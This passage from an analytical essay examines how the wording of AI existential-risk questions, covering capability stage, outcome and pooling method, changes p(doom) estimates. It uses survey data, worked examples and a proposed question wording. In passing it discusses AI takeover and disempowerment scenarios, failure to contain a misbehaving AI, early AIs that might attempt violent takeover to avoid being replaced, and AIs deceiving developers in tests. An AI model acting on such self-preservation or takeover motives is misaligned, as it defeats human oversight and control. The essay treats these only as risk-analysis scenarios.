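The outcome a question asks about can also change the answer, especially if the question uses a word like "doom". In an online poll, 21 people chose the mildest scenario they would still call doom. The options ranged from extinction and mass suffering, through bloodless takeovers after which human welfare rises rapidly, to futures in which everyone is much richer but less equal. About 80% of respondents did not count disempowerment as doom.

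Twelve people or fewer answered the later questions, which supposed that AGI exists. The median estimate was 15% for a catastrophe with mass loss of life and 15% for disempowerment without one. Someone who held both views would have a p(doom) of 15% or 30%, depending on whether the term covers one outcome or both. With so few volunteers, the percentages are almost useless as evidence of wider opinion, but they show how easily two people using different definitions could misunderstand each other.

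The poll's author gave 15% for mass death and 60% for disempowerment without it, so their p(doom) is either 15% or 75%, depending on whether disempowerment counts. Their reasons for the two figures also involve different systems. The 15% partly reflects the possibility that early AIs might expect developers to replace them soon and so attempt a violent takeover despite poor odds. The 60% reflects the view that people could not keep a vastly more intelligent system obedient in the long run. Counting disempowerment therefore adds a later capability stage as well as a milder outcome.

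Another writer argued that a 20% p(doom) is compatible with a 90–98% chance of existential catastrophe, if the term includes any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. AI might leave people the solar system and keep the billions of galaxies that humanity could otherwise have reached. Many people would not call that doom, since the survivors might live better than anyone does today.

Critics of this argument thought it perverse to put such a future in the same category as everyone's violent death. One critic also doubted that an AI would take nearly everything and still respect human boundaries. The writer replied that a superintelligence would give up very little by sparing humanity, but a great deal by sharing the universe. Whichever side is right about the likely future, readers can infer little about a person's estimate for permanent loss of control from their low estimate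 for extinction.

The choice of outcome also affects how far apart two groups seem. Karger told Rodriguez that the tournament's experts put the probability of extinction from any cause by 2100 six times as high as the superforecasters did, but the probability of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people only about twice as high (20% against 9%).

### The effects side by side

For each change of wording, the table gives the higher answer divided by the lower one. The risk figures are medians for 2100, except those from the poll, which had no deadline.

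| Change of wording | Respondents | Answers | Ratio | Problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stage condition added** | | | | |
| AGI assumed by 2070 | Superforecasters | 0.225% → 1% | 4.4 | The second question gave no cause of extinction |
| AGI assumed by 2070 | AI experts | 2% → 6% | 3 | Same problem |
| Rapid instead of slow progress to 2030 | Expert panel | 2% → 10% | 5 | Speed of progress changes along with ability |
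| **Outcome changed** | | | | |
| Over 10% of people die, instead of near-extinction | Superforecasters | 0.38% → 2.13% | 5.6 | Weaker AI could cause the milder outcome |
| Over 10% of people die, instead of near-extinction | AI experts | 3% → 12% | 4 | Same problem |
| Disempowerment added to mass death | Online poll | 15% → 30% | 2 | Tiny sample, and adding medians is only a rough guide |
| **Answer format changed** | | | | |
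| Odds with examples, instead of percentages | Public | 2% → 1 in 30 million | 600,000 | Format and examples changed together |
| **System redefined** | | | | |
| Transformative AI instead of AGI | Superforecasters | 1% → 1% | 1 | Neither question gave a cause of extinction |
| Transformative AI instead of AGI | AI experts | 6% → 3% | 2 | Same problem, with only 21–23 experts |
| All occupations instead of all tasks | AI researchers | 24 → 93 years | 3.9 | Waiting times from 2023, not risks |

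Adding a condition about AI's capability stage changes estimates by about as much as changing the outcome in the question, mostly between threefold and sixfold. The two effects are hard to separate because weaker systems can cause a milder outcome. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, replacing existential catastrophe with mass death raised the sceptics' estimate far more than the concerned group's, so no single correction factor would work for everyone.

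Answers to the same question differ by more than most of these ratios. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90% of AI researchers' answers about "future AI advances" ran from 0% to 70%. Some of that spread may come from the capability stage each researcher had in mind, but none of these experiments measured how much.

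### Whether respondents notice the stage

Naming the capability stage in a question might change the answers very little. The AI Impacts survey's four questions about disaster differ in what they assume and cover, yet their median answers were all 5% or 10%. Grace and colleagues call the answers mostly consistent, but respondents may have been expressing a general attitude, such as "unlikely but worrying", that would have led them to give the same numbers to almost any question about AI and extinction.

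Similarly, the public survey's median for extinction through nuclear war was 1% by both 2030 and 2050, although the second period is more than three times as long. The people who picked the lowest number on the list, whatever it was, also seem to have been expressing an attitude.

The forecasters in the table did change their answers when they had to assume AGI or rapid progress, but they answered more than one version of the question, so they could compare the versions and see which answer ought to be higher. Someone who receives only one version isn't prompted to make that comparison.

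The gap between answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation is stronger evidence against the objection, because each respondent saw only one of the two descriptions. Their answers depended heavily on the wording, although they had no logical reason to answer differently. Naming a capability stage in a risk question could therefore change answers substantially, though perhaps not in the way respondents' own beliefs would justify.

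Kauk suggests varying the wording of questions put to language models, which would be a cheap trial. He put the AI Impacts question about "future AI advances" to 241 models and got a median of 10%, with 90% of the models between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models had to choose a main cause, and 88% of their answers were "rogue AI". Kauk's prompt described this as the difficulty of controlling "agents far more intelligent than humans", so the option specified a late stage of capability as well as a cause. He acknowledges that the models' answers probably reflect published surveys. A test on them could not settle what AI researchers believe.

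A better experiment would randomly divide AI researchers into three groups. Everyone would estimate the percentage chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment by 2100. The first group would count catastrophes caused by any AI, the second only those that happen before an AI surpasses the best humans in practically every field, and the third only those that happen afterwards.

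Every AI catastrophe falls into exactly one of those two periods, so the means of the last two groups should add up to the mean of the first, apart from chance variation. If respondents only express an attitude, all three means would be about the same. If each were 15%, for example, the two parts would add up to 30%. If each group had about 650 people, like the smaller groups in the 2023 survey, and answers varied as much as they did then, chance would rarely produce a discrepancy of more than four percentage points.

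The experiment would also need two control groups, because people may overestimate any specific kind of disaster. The AI Impacts question about loss of control, for example, got higher answers than the more general question that included it. One control group could estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe before 2060, and the other the chance between 2060 and 2100. If their combined estimates exceeded the estimate of total risk by as much as the combined estimates for the stages did, the cause would be splitting up the risk in general. A much larger excess for the stages would suggest that respondents pay less attention to the AI's capability than to the date.

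## Combining estimates that assume different systems

Nobody has run that experiment, so anyone who wants one overall figure for the risk from AI has to combine answers to existing questions. Doing so can make people appear to disagree when they agree, or the reverse.

### Three answers from one set of beliefs

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carla hold exactly the same beliefs. They give human-level AI a 90% chance of arriving this century and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrives. If it arrives and causes none, they give superintelligence an 80% chance of following this century and, if it follows, a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The two-stage formula gives their total:

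0.90 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.045 + 0.137 = 0.182

A journalist asks Ana, Ben and Carla for "the risk from AI". Ana thinks of human-level AI and answers 4.5%. Ben adds up the risk from both stages and answers 18.2%. Carla supposes that superintelligence already exists and answers 20%. The journalist then pools the three answers.

| Pooling method | Result |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 14.2% |
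| Geometric mean of odds | 12.1% |
| Median | 18.2% |

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Ana's odds are 0.047, Ben's 0.222 and Carla's 0.25. The geometric mean of these odds, which is the cube root of their product, is 0.138. This converts to a probability of 12.1% (0.138 ÷ 1.138).

Both means are too low, since all three people put the total at 18.2%. The median is right only because Ben happened to answer the question the journalist had in mind and his answer fell in the middle. If he had thought of human-level AI, as Ana did, the median would be 4.5%. The journalist might also report that experts disagree by a factor of more than four, even though these three agree on everything.

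### One answer from opposite beliefs

Suppose Dina and Erik both put the total risk at 10%. Dina attributes nine of the ten percentage points to human-level AI and one to superintelligence, and Erik does the reverse. All three methods give 10%, so Dina and Erik appear to agree perfectly.

A programme that halved the risk from human-level AI would cut Dina's total to 5.5% but Erik's only to 9.5%, ignoring the slightly higher chance that humanity would then survive to face superintelligence. Dina should want most of the money spent on this programme, while Erik might prefer to save the money or spend it on stopping anyone from building superintelligence.

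Budget allocations can hide the same disagreement. Hadshar reports that participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament divided an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among several kinds of risk. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, although superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. The category was labeled only "AI", so two people could assign it the same amount but intend it for different projects.

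### What the pooling methods take for granted

Standard pooling theory assumes that everyone in the group assigns probabilities to the same propositions. Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in their philosophical survey *Opinion Pooling*, admit that this assumption usually fails in practice. It fails for Ana, Ben and Carla because their numbers are probabilities of three different things.

The methods also make different assumptions about why people disagree. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who has heard 10% from one expert and 1% from another. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. The arithmetic mean is right if exactly one expert is correct and nobody knows which. The geometric mean, which gives more weight to a confident 1%, makes more sense if both experts have useful evidence about the same event. A median protects against a few careless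 or extreme answers. None of these situations matches that of two experts who are each right about a different AI.

Theorists mostly prefer geometric methods for combining evidence. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) argues that taking the arithmetic mean of probabilities can be defended as a fair procedure but not as a way of getting closer to the truth. It recommends geometric pooling when people share the same information, and a related method that multiplies probabilities when each person has private information. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* finds that the arithmetic mean distorts the forecasters' information and makes the result underconfident.

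In a test on about 850 settled Metaculus questions, the geometric mean of odds had an average error score of 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the arithmetic mean (zero is perfect). Giving recent forecasts more weight mattered more than the choice of method. But everyone forecasting on a given question saw the same wording and the same rules for settling it, so the test can't show which method works best when people are answering different questions.

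Splitting the risk by stage doesn't necessarily fix the problem, because the result of geometric pooling depends on how finely the possibilities are divided. For example, Dina gives 9% to a catastrophe from human-level AI, 1% to one from superintelligence and 90% to neither, while Erik gives 1%, 9% and 90%. Geometric pooling multiplies each pair of probabilities, takes the square roots and rescales them to add up to 100%. This gives a total risk of 6.25%, although both people put it at 10%. Arithmetic averaging gives 5%, 5% and 90%, which keeps the total at 10%.

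Another method is to pool the inputs to each estimate and then calculate the total. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, call this a premise-based approach. If Dina and Erik are certain that both kinds of AI will arrive unless a catastrophe comes first, Dina's stage hazards are 9% and 1.1%, and Erik's are 1% and 9.1%. Averaging the hazards gives 5% and 5.1%, for a total of 9.8%. That is close to each person's total of 10%, but neither of them thinks the risk is split evenly between the stages. Anyone who publishes such a pool should also publish the individual answers.

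### What a reader can recover

A person's estimate for one stage is a lower bound on their total, because the total can't be smaller than any of its parts. Ana's 4.5% means her total is at least 4.5%. Similarly, a person's estimate for extinction is a lower bound on their estimate for existential catastrophe, and their estimate of the risk by 2050 is a lower bound on their estimate of the risk by 2100.

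A conditional estimate gives a lower bound on total risk once the same person has estimated the chance of the condition. Carla's 20% assumes that superintelligence arrives with no earlier catastrophe, which she thinks is 68.4% likely (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80). Her total is therefore at least 13.7% (0.684 × 0.20). It could be as high as 45.3% if weaker AI causes a catastrophe in every case where her condition fails. Without the 68.4%, her 20% would put no useful limit on the total.

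These lower bounds also hold for medians, as with the AI Impacts extinction questions. Sandberg and Bostrom's participants gave a median of 5% for extinction by superintelligence, so if they were consistent, their median for extinction by any AI would have been at least 5%.

Adding figures for different stages is safe only if they come from the same person. Suppose Farid and Hana both assign 4.5 percentage points of risk to human-level AI, 5 to AI that automates AI research and 8.7 to superintelligence. Farid groups the first two stages as "early AI" and reports 9.5% for them. Hana groups the last two as "beyond human level" and reports 13.7%. Adding their figures counts the middle stage twice and gives 23.2%, although both believe the total risk is 18.2%.

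Adding estimates from different authors can give an impossible total even when the boundaries between capability stages are clear. If one author gives a 60% chance of catastrophe from human-level AI and another gives a 70% chance of catastrophe from superintelligence, the sum is 130%. The second author must think the world has at least a 70% chance of getting past human-level AI without a catastrophe, but the first author's estimate implies a chance of at most 40%.

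Mathematical methods for filling in missing probabilities cannot replace asking people for them. Elkin and Pettigrew describe Pettigrew's proposal to spread each person's unassigned probability as evenly as possible and then pool the results. Ana has accounted for only 4.5%, so this method would divide the other 95.5% equally between a catastrophe from superintelligence and no catastrophe. Her total probability of catastrophe would be about 52%, nearly three times what she believes.

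### Nine figures in one table

Hadshar lists the tournament's forecasts of near-extinction from AI alongside seven other figures, including one from James Fodor and two from the Future Fund, the FTX Foundation's grant-making programme. The table adds the kind of AI each estimate refers to.

| Source | Figure | Outcome | AI specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 0.38% by 2100 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | Any |
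| Tournament AI experts | 3% by 2100 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | Any |
| Ord | 10% by 2120 | Existential catastrophe | Surpasses people at nearly everything, as a minimum |
| Carlsmith | 5% by 2070 | Existential catastrophe | APS system, as a minimum |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 5% by 2100 | Extinction | Superintelligence |
| Metaculus | 1.9% by 2100 | Population falls by over 95% | Any |
| Fodor | 0.0005% by 2120 | Existential catastrophe | "Unaligned" AI, ability not stated |
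| Future Fund | 5.8%, dated 2070 | Extinction or drastic loss of potential | AGI that escapes control |
| Future Fund, lower prize threshold | 1.4%, dated 2070 | Extinction or drastic loss of potential | AGI that escapes control |

Hadshar warns that the estimates use different definitions and dates, but her warning doesn't mention the level of AI they assume. That level also differs, as shown by phrases such as "superintelligent AI" and "loss of control of AGI" in her footnotes, which quote the wording behind most of the figures.

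The Future Fund's 5.8% needs the most care. The fund gave a 15% chance of catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. It gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2043 and a 60% chance by 2100, and a straight line between those dates gives about 39% by 2070. Multiplying 39% by 15% is a sound way to remove the condition, and it gives 5.8%. However, the fund's 2070 deadline applies only to AGI's arrival and the catastrophe could come later, whereas Carlsmith's 5% covers only catastrophes by 2070. The fund's other figure, 1.4%, comes from a threshold for winning a prize in an essay contest and isn't a forecast.

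A separate part of Hadshar's comparison, on catastrophes that kill over 10% of people, includes Carlsmith's figure of about 14%. That figure is the product of Carlsmith's first four premises, the fourth of which requires $1 trillion of damage but no particular number of deaths.

Hadshar doesn't pool the nine estimates. Their median is 3% and their mean is 3.6%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 1.1%, or 2.9% without Fodor's estimate. Because the estimates assume different systems, none of these results is the probability of a well-defined event.

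Michael Aird, who compiled a public spreadsheet of existential risk estimates, last updated in May 2023, warns that it is often hard to know what an estimate covers or what conditions it assumes. He says most entries in the same category differ in exactly what they estimate, for example in the time period or in whether the figure covers only extinction or existential catastrophe more broadly. He also doubts that the estimates are independent, because many of the people who made them had seen one another's figures.

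Aird explains why he collected the estimates in Convergence Analysis' *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020). Many people, including him, had made important decisions based partly on the informal 2008 survey, and he expected Ord's numbers to have the same influence for years. He hoped that seeing many estimates would keep readers from anchoring on one, because the various anchors would partly cancel out. That is a good reason to browse the spreadsheet, but not to average its estimates. Averaging can cancel out errors in different directions, but estimates about different systems can differ without any of them being wrong.

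### Multiplying other people's steps

One entry in the Future Fund's 2022 contest pooled 42 survey respondents' probability estimates for each step in an argument much like Carlsmith's. The respondents were readers of Alexander's blog and two online forums, and 14 of them considered themselves at least marginally expert.

The author simulated 5,000 estimates, each made by picking a randomly chosen respondent's answer to every step and multiplying the answers together. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method to study why people see no sign of alien civilisations. Just over half of the simulated estimates were below 3%. The headline figure of 1.6% came from the geometric mean of the odds across all the simulated estimates. Multiplying the average answer for each step would have given 18.7%.

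The result is low because the probabilities are multiplied. If the answer to any one step is 10%, the product can't be higher than 10%. When people are very unsure about several steps, many random combinations of answers will include at least one very low answer, which makes the product low too.

Critics accepted the arithmetic but rejected the headline estimate of 1.6%. The simulations gave a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points of risk (0.076 × 0.35), so the overall probability can't be 1.6%. Someone deciding whether to accept a bet should use the arithmetic mean of the simulations, which was about 9.7%. The author replied that any single number was misleading and that the spread was the real finding, since a low-risk world and a high-risk world call for different policies.

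Another objection was that mixing answers from different respondents hides the fact that someone pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the others. When the author kept each person's answers together, the arithmetic mean rose to 17.3% and the geometric figure to 2.3%. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each step raised the geometric figure in the simulations to about 7%. The same survey can therefore support anything from 1.6% to almost 19%. When asked directly, nearly all the respondents had given a total above 1.6%.

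The survey's respondents probably did not all have the same system in mind. The survey asked about "AGI" and set no deadline for the catastrophe. One respondent dated the invention of AGI in the past and explained that this was deliberate, while seven expected it after 2070. The respondent who thought AGI already existed in 2022 was surely imagining something weaker than an AI that could design lethal nanotechnology. Experts and others differed most on whether people could contain a misbehaving AI. Experts put the chance that containment would fail at roughly three in four, and the others put it at about one in two. Containment is the step that should depend most on the AI's ability, so the experts may have had a stronger system in mind, though they may just have been more pessimistic about the same one.

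People who expected AGI by 2070 did not give significantly different answers from those who expected it later, which is a little evidence on the other side. But the later group was so small that only a large difference would have been detected.

If respondents did imagine different systems, random mixing would produce estimates for AIs that none of them had in mind. Suppose two people agree that human-level AI has a 50% chance of turning hostile and, if it does, a 10% chance of defeating people's defences, for a risk of 5%. They also agree that superintelligence has only a 25% chance of turning hostile, thanks to years of safety research, but an 80% chance of defeating people's defences if it does, for a risk of 20%. One answers for human-level AI and the other for superintelligence. Mixing their answers adds an estimate of 40%, for an AI as likely to turn hostile as human-level AI but as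 powerful as superintelligence, and one of 2.5%, for an AI as likely to turn hostile as superintelligence but only as powerful as human-level AI. The spread from 2.5% to 40% would look like deep uncertainty, even though the two people agree on the risk from each system.

The essay acknowledges a closely related limit. The model assumes that developers build only one AGI, and the essay suggests that people were implicitly judging whichever one came closest to causing a catastrophe. If containing one AGI doesn't ensure that people can contain the next, the essay says, the model seriously misdescribes the problem.

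### Whether large samples solve the problem

The largest surveys of AI researchers have thousands of respondents and usually report medians, so misreadings of a question should do no harm if they are few or if those in opposite directions balance. If a hundred people all shared Ana's beliefs, 49 could answer for human-level AI alone and the median would still be 18.2%.

When people's beliefs differ, the median can shift even if only a minority report part of the risk instead of the total. For example, a hundred people might put the total risk at 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% or 64%, with twenty people at each level and a median of 16%. If six people at each level report only the risk from human-level AI, and that risk is a quarter of their total, the median drops to 8%. The wide gaps between these round numbers exaggerate the effect. With a smooth spread of similar width, the median would drop by about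 a third.

Asking ten thousand people instead of a hundred would reduce the random error but leave this shift the same size. Comparing two surveys is safer, because the shift cancels out if the same share of people read the question the same way each time. But that share may change as AI improves. People asked about "future AI advances" today have capable chatbots to picture, which didn't exist in 2016.

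Nobody has measured how many respondents think only of early systems. If it is one in fifty, the objection is right and using medians solves the problem. The share is probably larger, because the tournament's teams openly disagreed about which AI they were discussing.

### Whether the probabilities mean anything

A more radical objection is that nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe well enough for extra detail to matter. One version, from an online essay, contrasts AI with asteroids. Astronomers who start with different opinions about an approaching asteroid converge on nearly the same probability of impact, because they agree on the physics and new observations bear directly on the answer. People who disagree about AI disagree about the mechanism, and their theories predict almost the same events before any catastrophe.

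Suppose one theory implies a 1% risk of AI catastrophe each year and another implies 0.1%. Someone who initially thinks the two theories equally likely, and then sees ten years without a catastrophe, should still give the higher-risk theory about a 48% chance according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Because the evidence barely changes the estimate, it still depends mostly on the person's starting assumptions.

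A critic replied that people can reason about events they have never seen. Aliens whose planet had never been hit, for example, could still work out what a moon-sized meteor would do. The critic argued that facts about algorithms, economics and politics likewise bear on the danger from AI. The essayist answered that having many facts is not enough, because they must also favour one theory over the other. Some facts surely do, such as how often AI systems deceive their developers in tests, but people who disagree about AI often interpret even those results in opposite ways.

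The essay gives good reasons to distrust estimates given to a decimal place. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord as saying that his figures are meant only "to show the right order of magnitude". To the nearest factor of ten, Ana's 4.5% and Ben's 18.2% are both 1 in 10, so anyone who needs only that much accuracy can ignore the difference between their questions.

But forecasters who are unsure how large a risk is should still specify its source. Dina and Erik could each be wrong by a factor of three and still have good reasons to want different precautions. As a remedy, the essay suggests that rival camps agree in advance on an observable event that would have to come before a catastrophe, such as an AI illegally acquiring $100 million of computing power, and on how seeing it should change their estimates. They could hardly agree on such an event without first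 describing what the AI involved can do.

Events can also test an estimate for an early stage sooner than one for the whole future. Suppose someone thinks human-level AI is equally likely to carry a 50% or a 5% risk of catastrophe. If that stage passes without a catastrophe, they should lower their probability that the risk was 50% to about 34%. Estimates of the risk from superintelligence would still rest largely on theory until something much closer to it exists.

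The essay also points out that nobody can confirm a "permanent" loss of humanity's potential, because people might recover later. A question meant to be settled must specify a finite period instead.

### A question with all five parts

The following wording fixes the outcome, cause, time limit, condition and failing system:

> What is the probability that, before the end of 2100, AI systems with aims that their developers and users did not intend will either cause human extinction or take control of the world's governments, armed forces or economy and keep it for at least fifty years despite human efforts to regain it, and that no AI taking part will surpass the best humans in practically every field? This probability is not conditional on anyone building a particular AI or on no other catastrophe coming first.

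| Part | What the question specifies |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Extinction, or at least fifty years of AI control |
| Cause | AI with unintended aims, which excludes misuse of obedient AI |
| Time limit | Extinction or the start of AI control by the end of 2100 |
| Condition | None |
| Failing system | Any AI short of superintelligence |

The fifty-year limit is a compromise. It would count a takeover that people reversed after sixty years, which may not be an existential catastrophe. The words "and that" also matter, because if the last clause began with "if" instead, respondents might suppose that superintelligence never arrives and give a conditional probability.

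A companion question would replace "will not surpass" with "will surpass". A takeover by a superintelligence would count toward this question even if a weaker AI had secretly given the superintelligence bad aims, as in the two-stage formula.

A third question would be how likely it is that superintelligence exists by the end of 2100 with no such catastrophe before it. If Ana, Ben and Carla's beliefs concern this same outcome and cause, each of them would answer 4.5% to the first question, 13.7% to the second and 68.4% to the third. A reader could add the first two answers to get the total of 18.2%, or divide the second by the third to get the 20% hazard of superintelligence.
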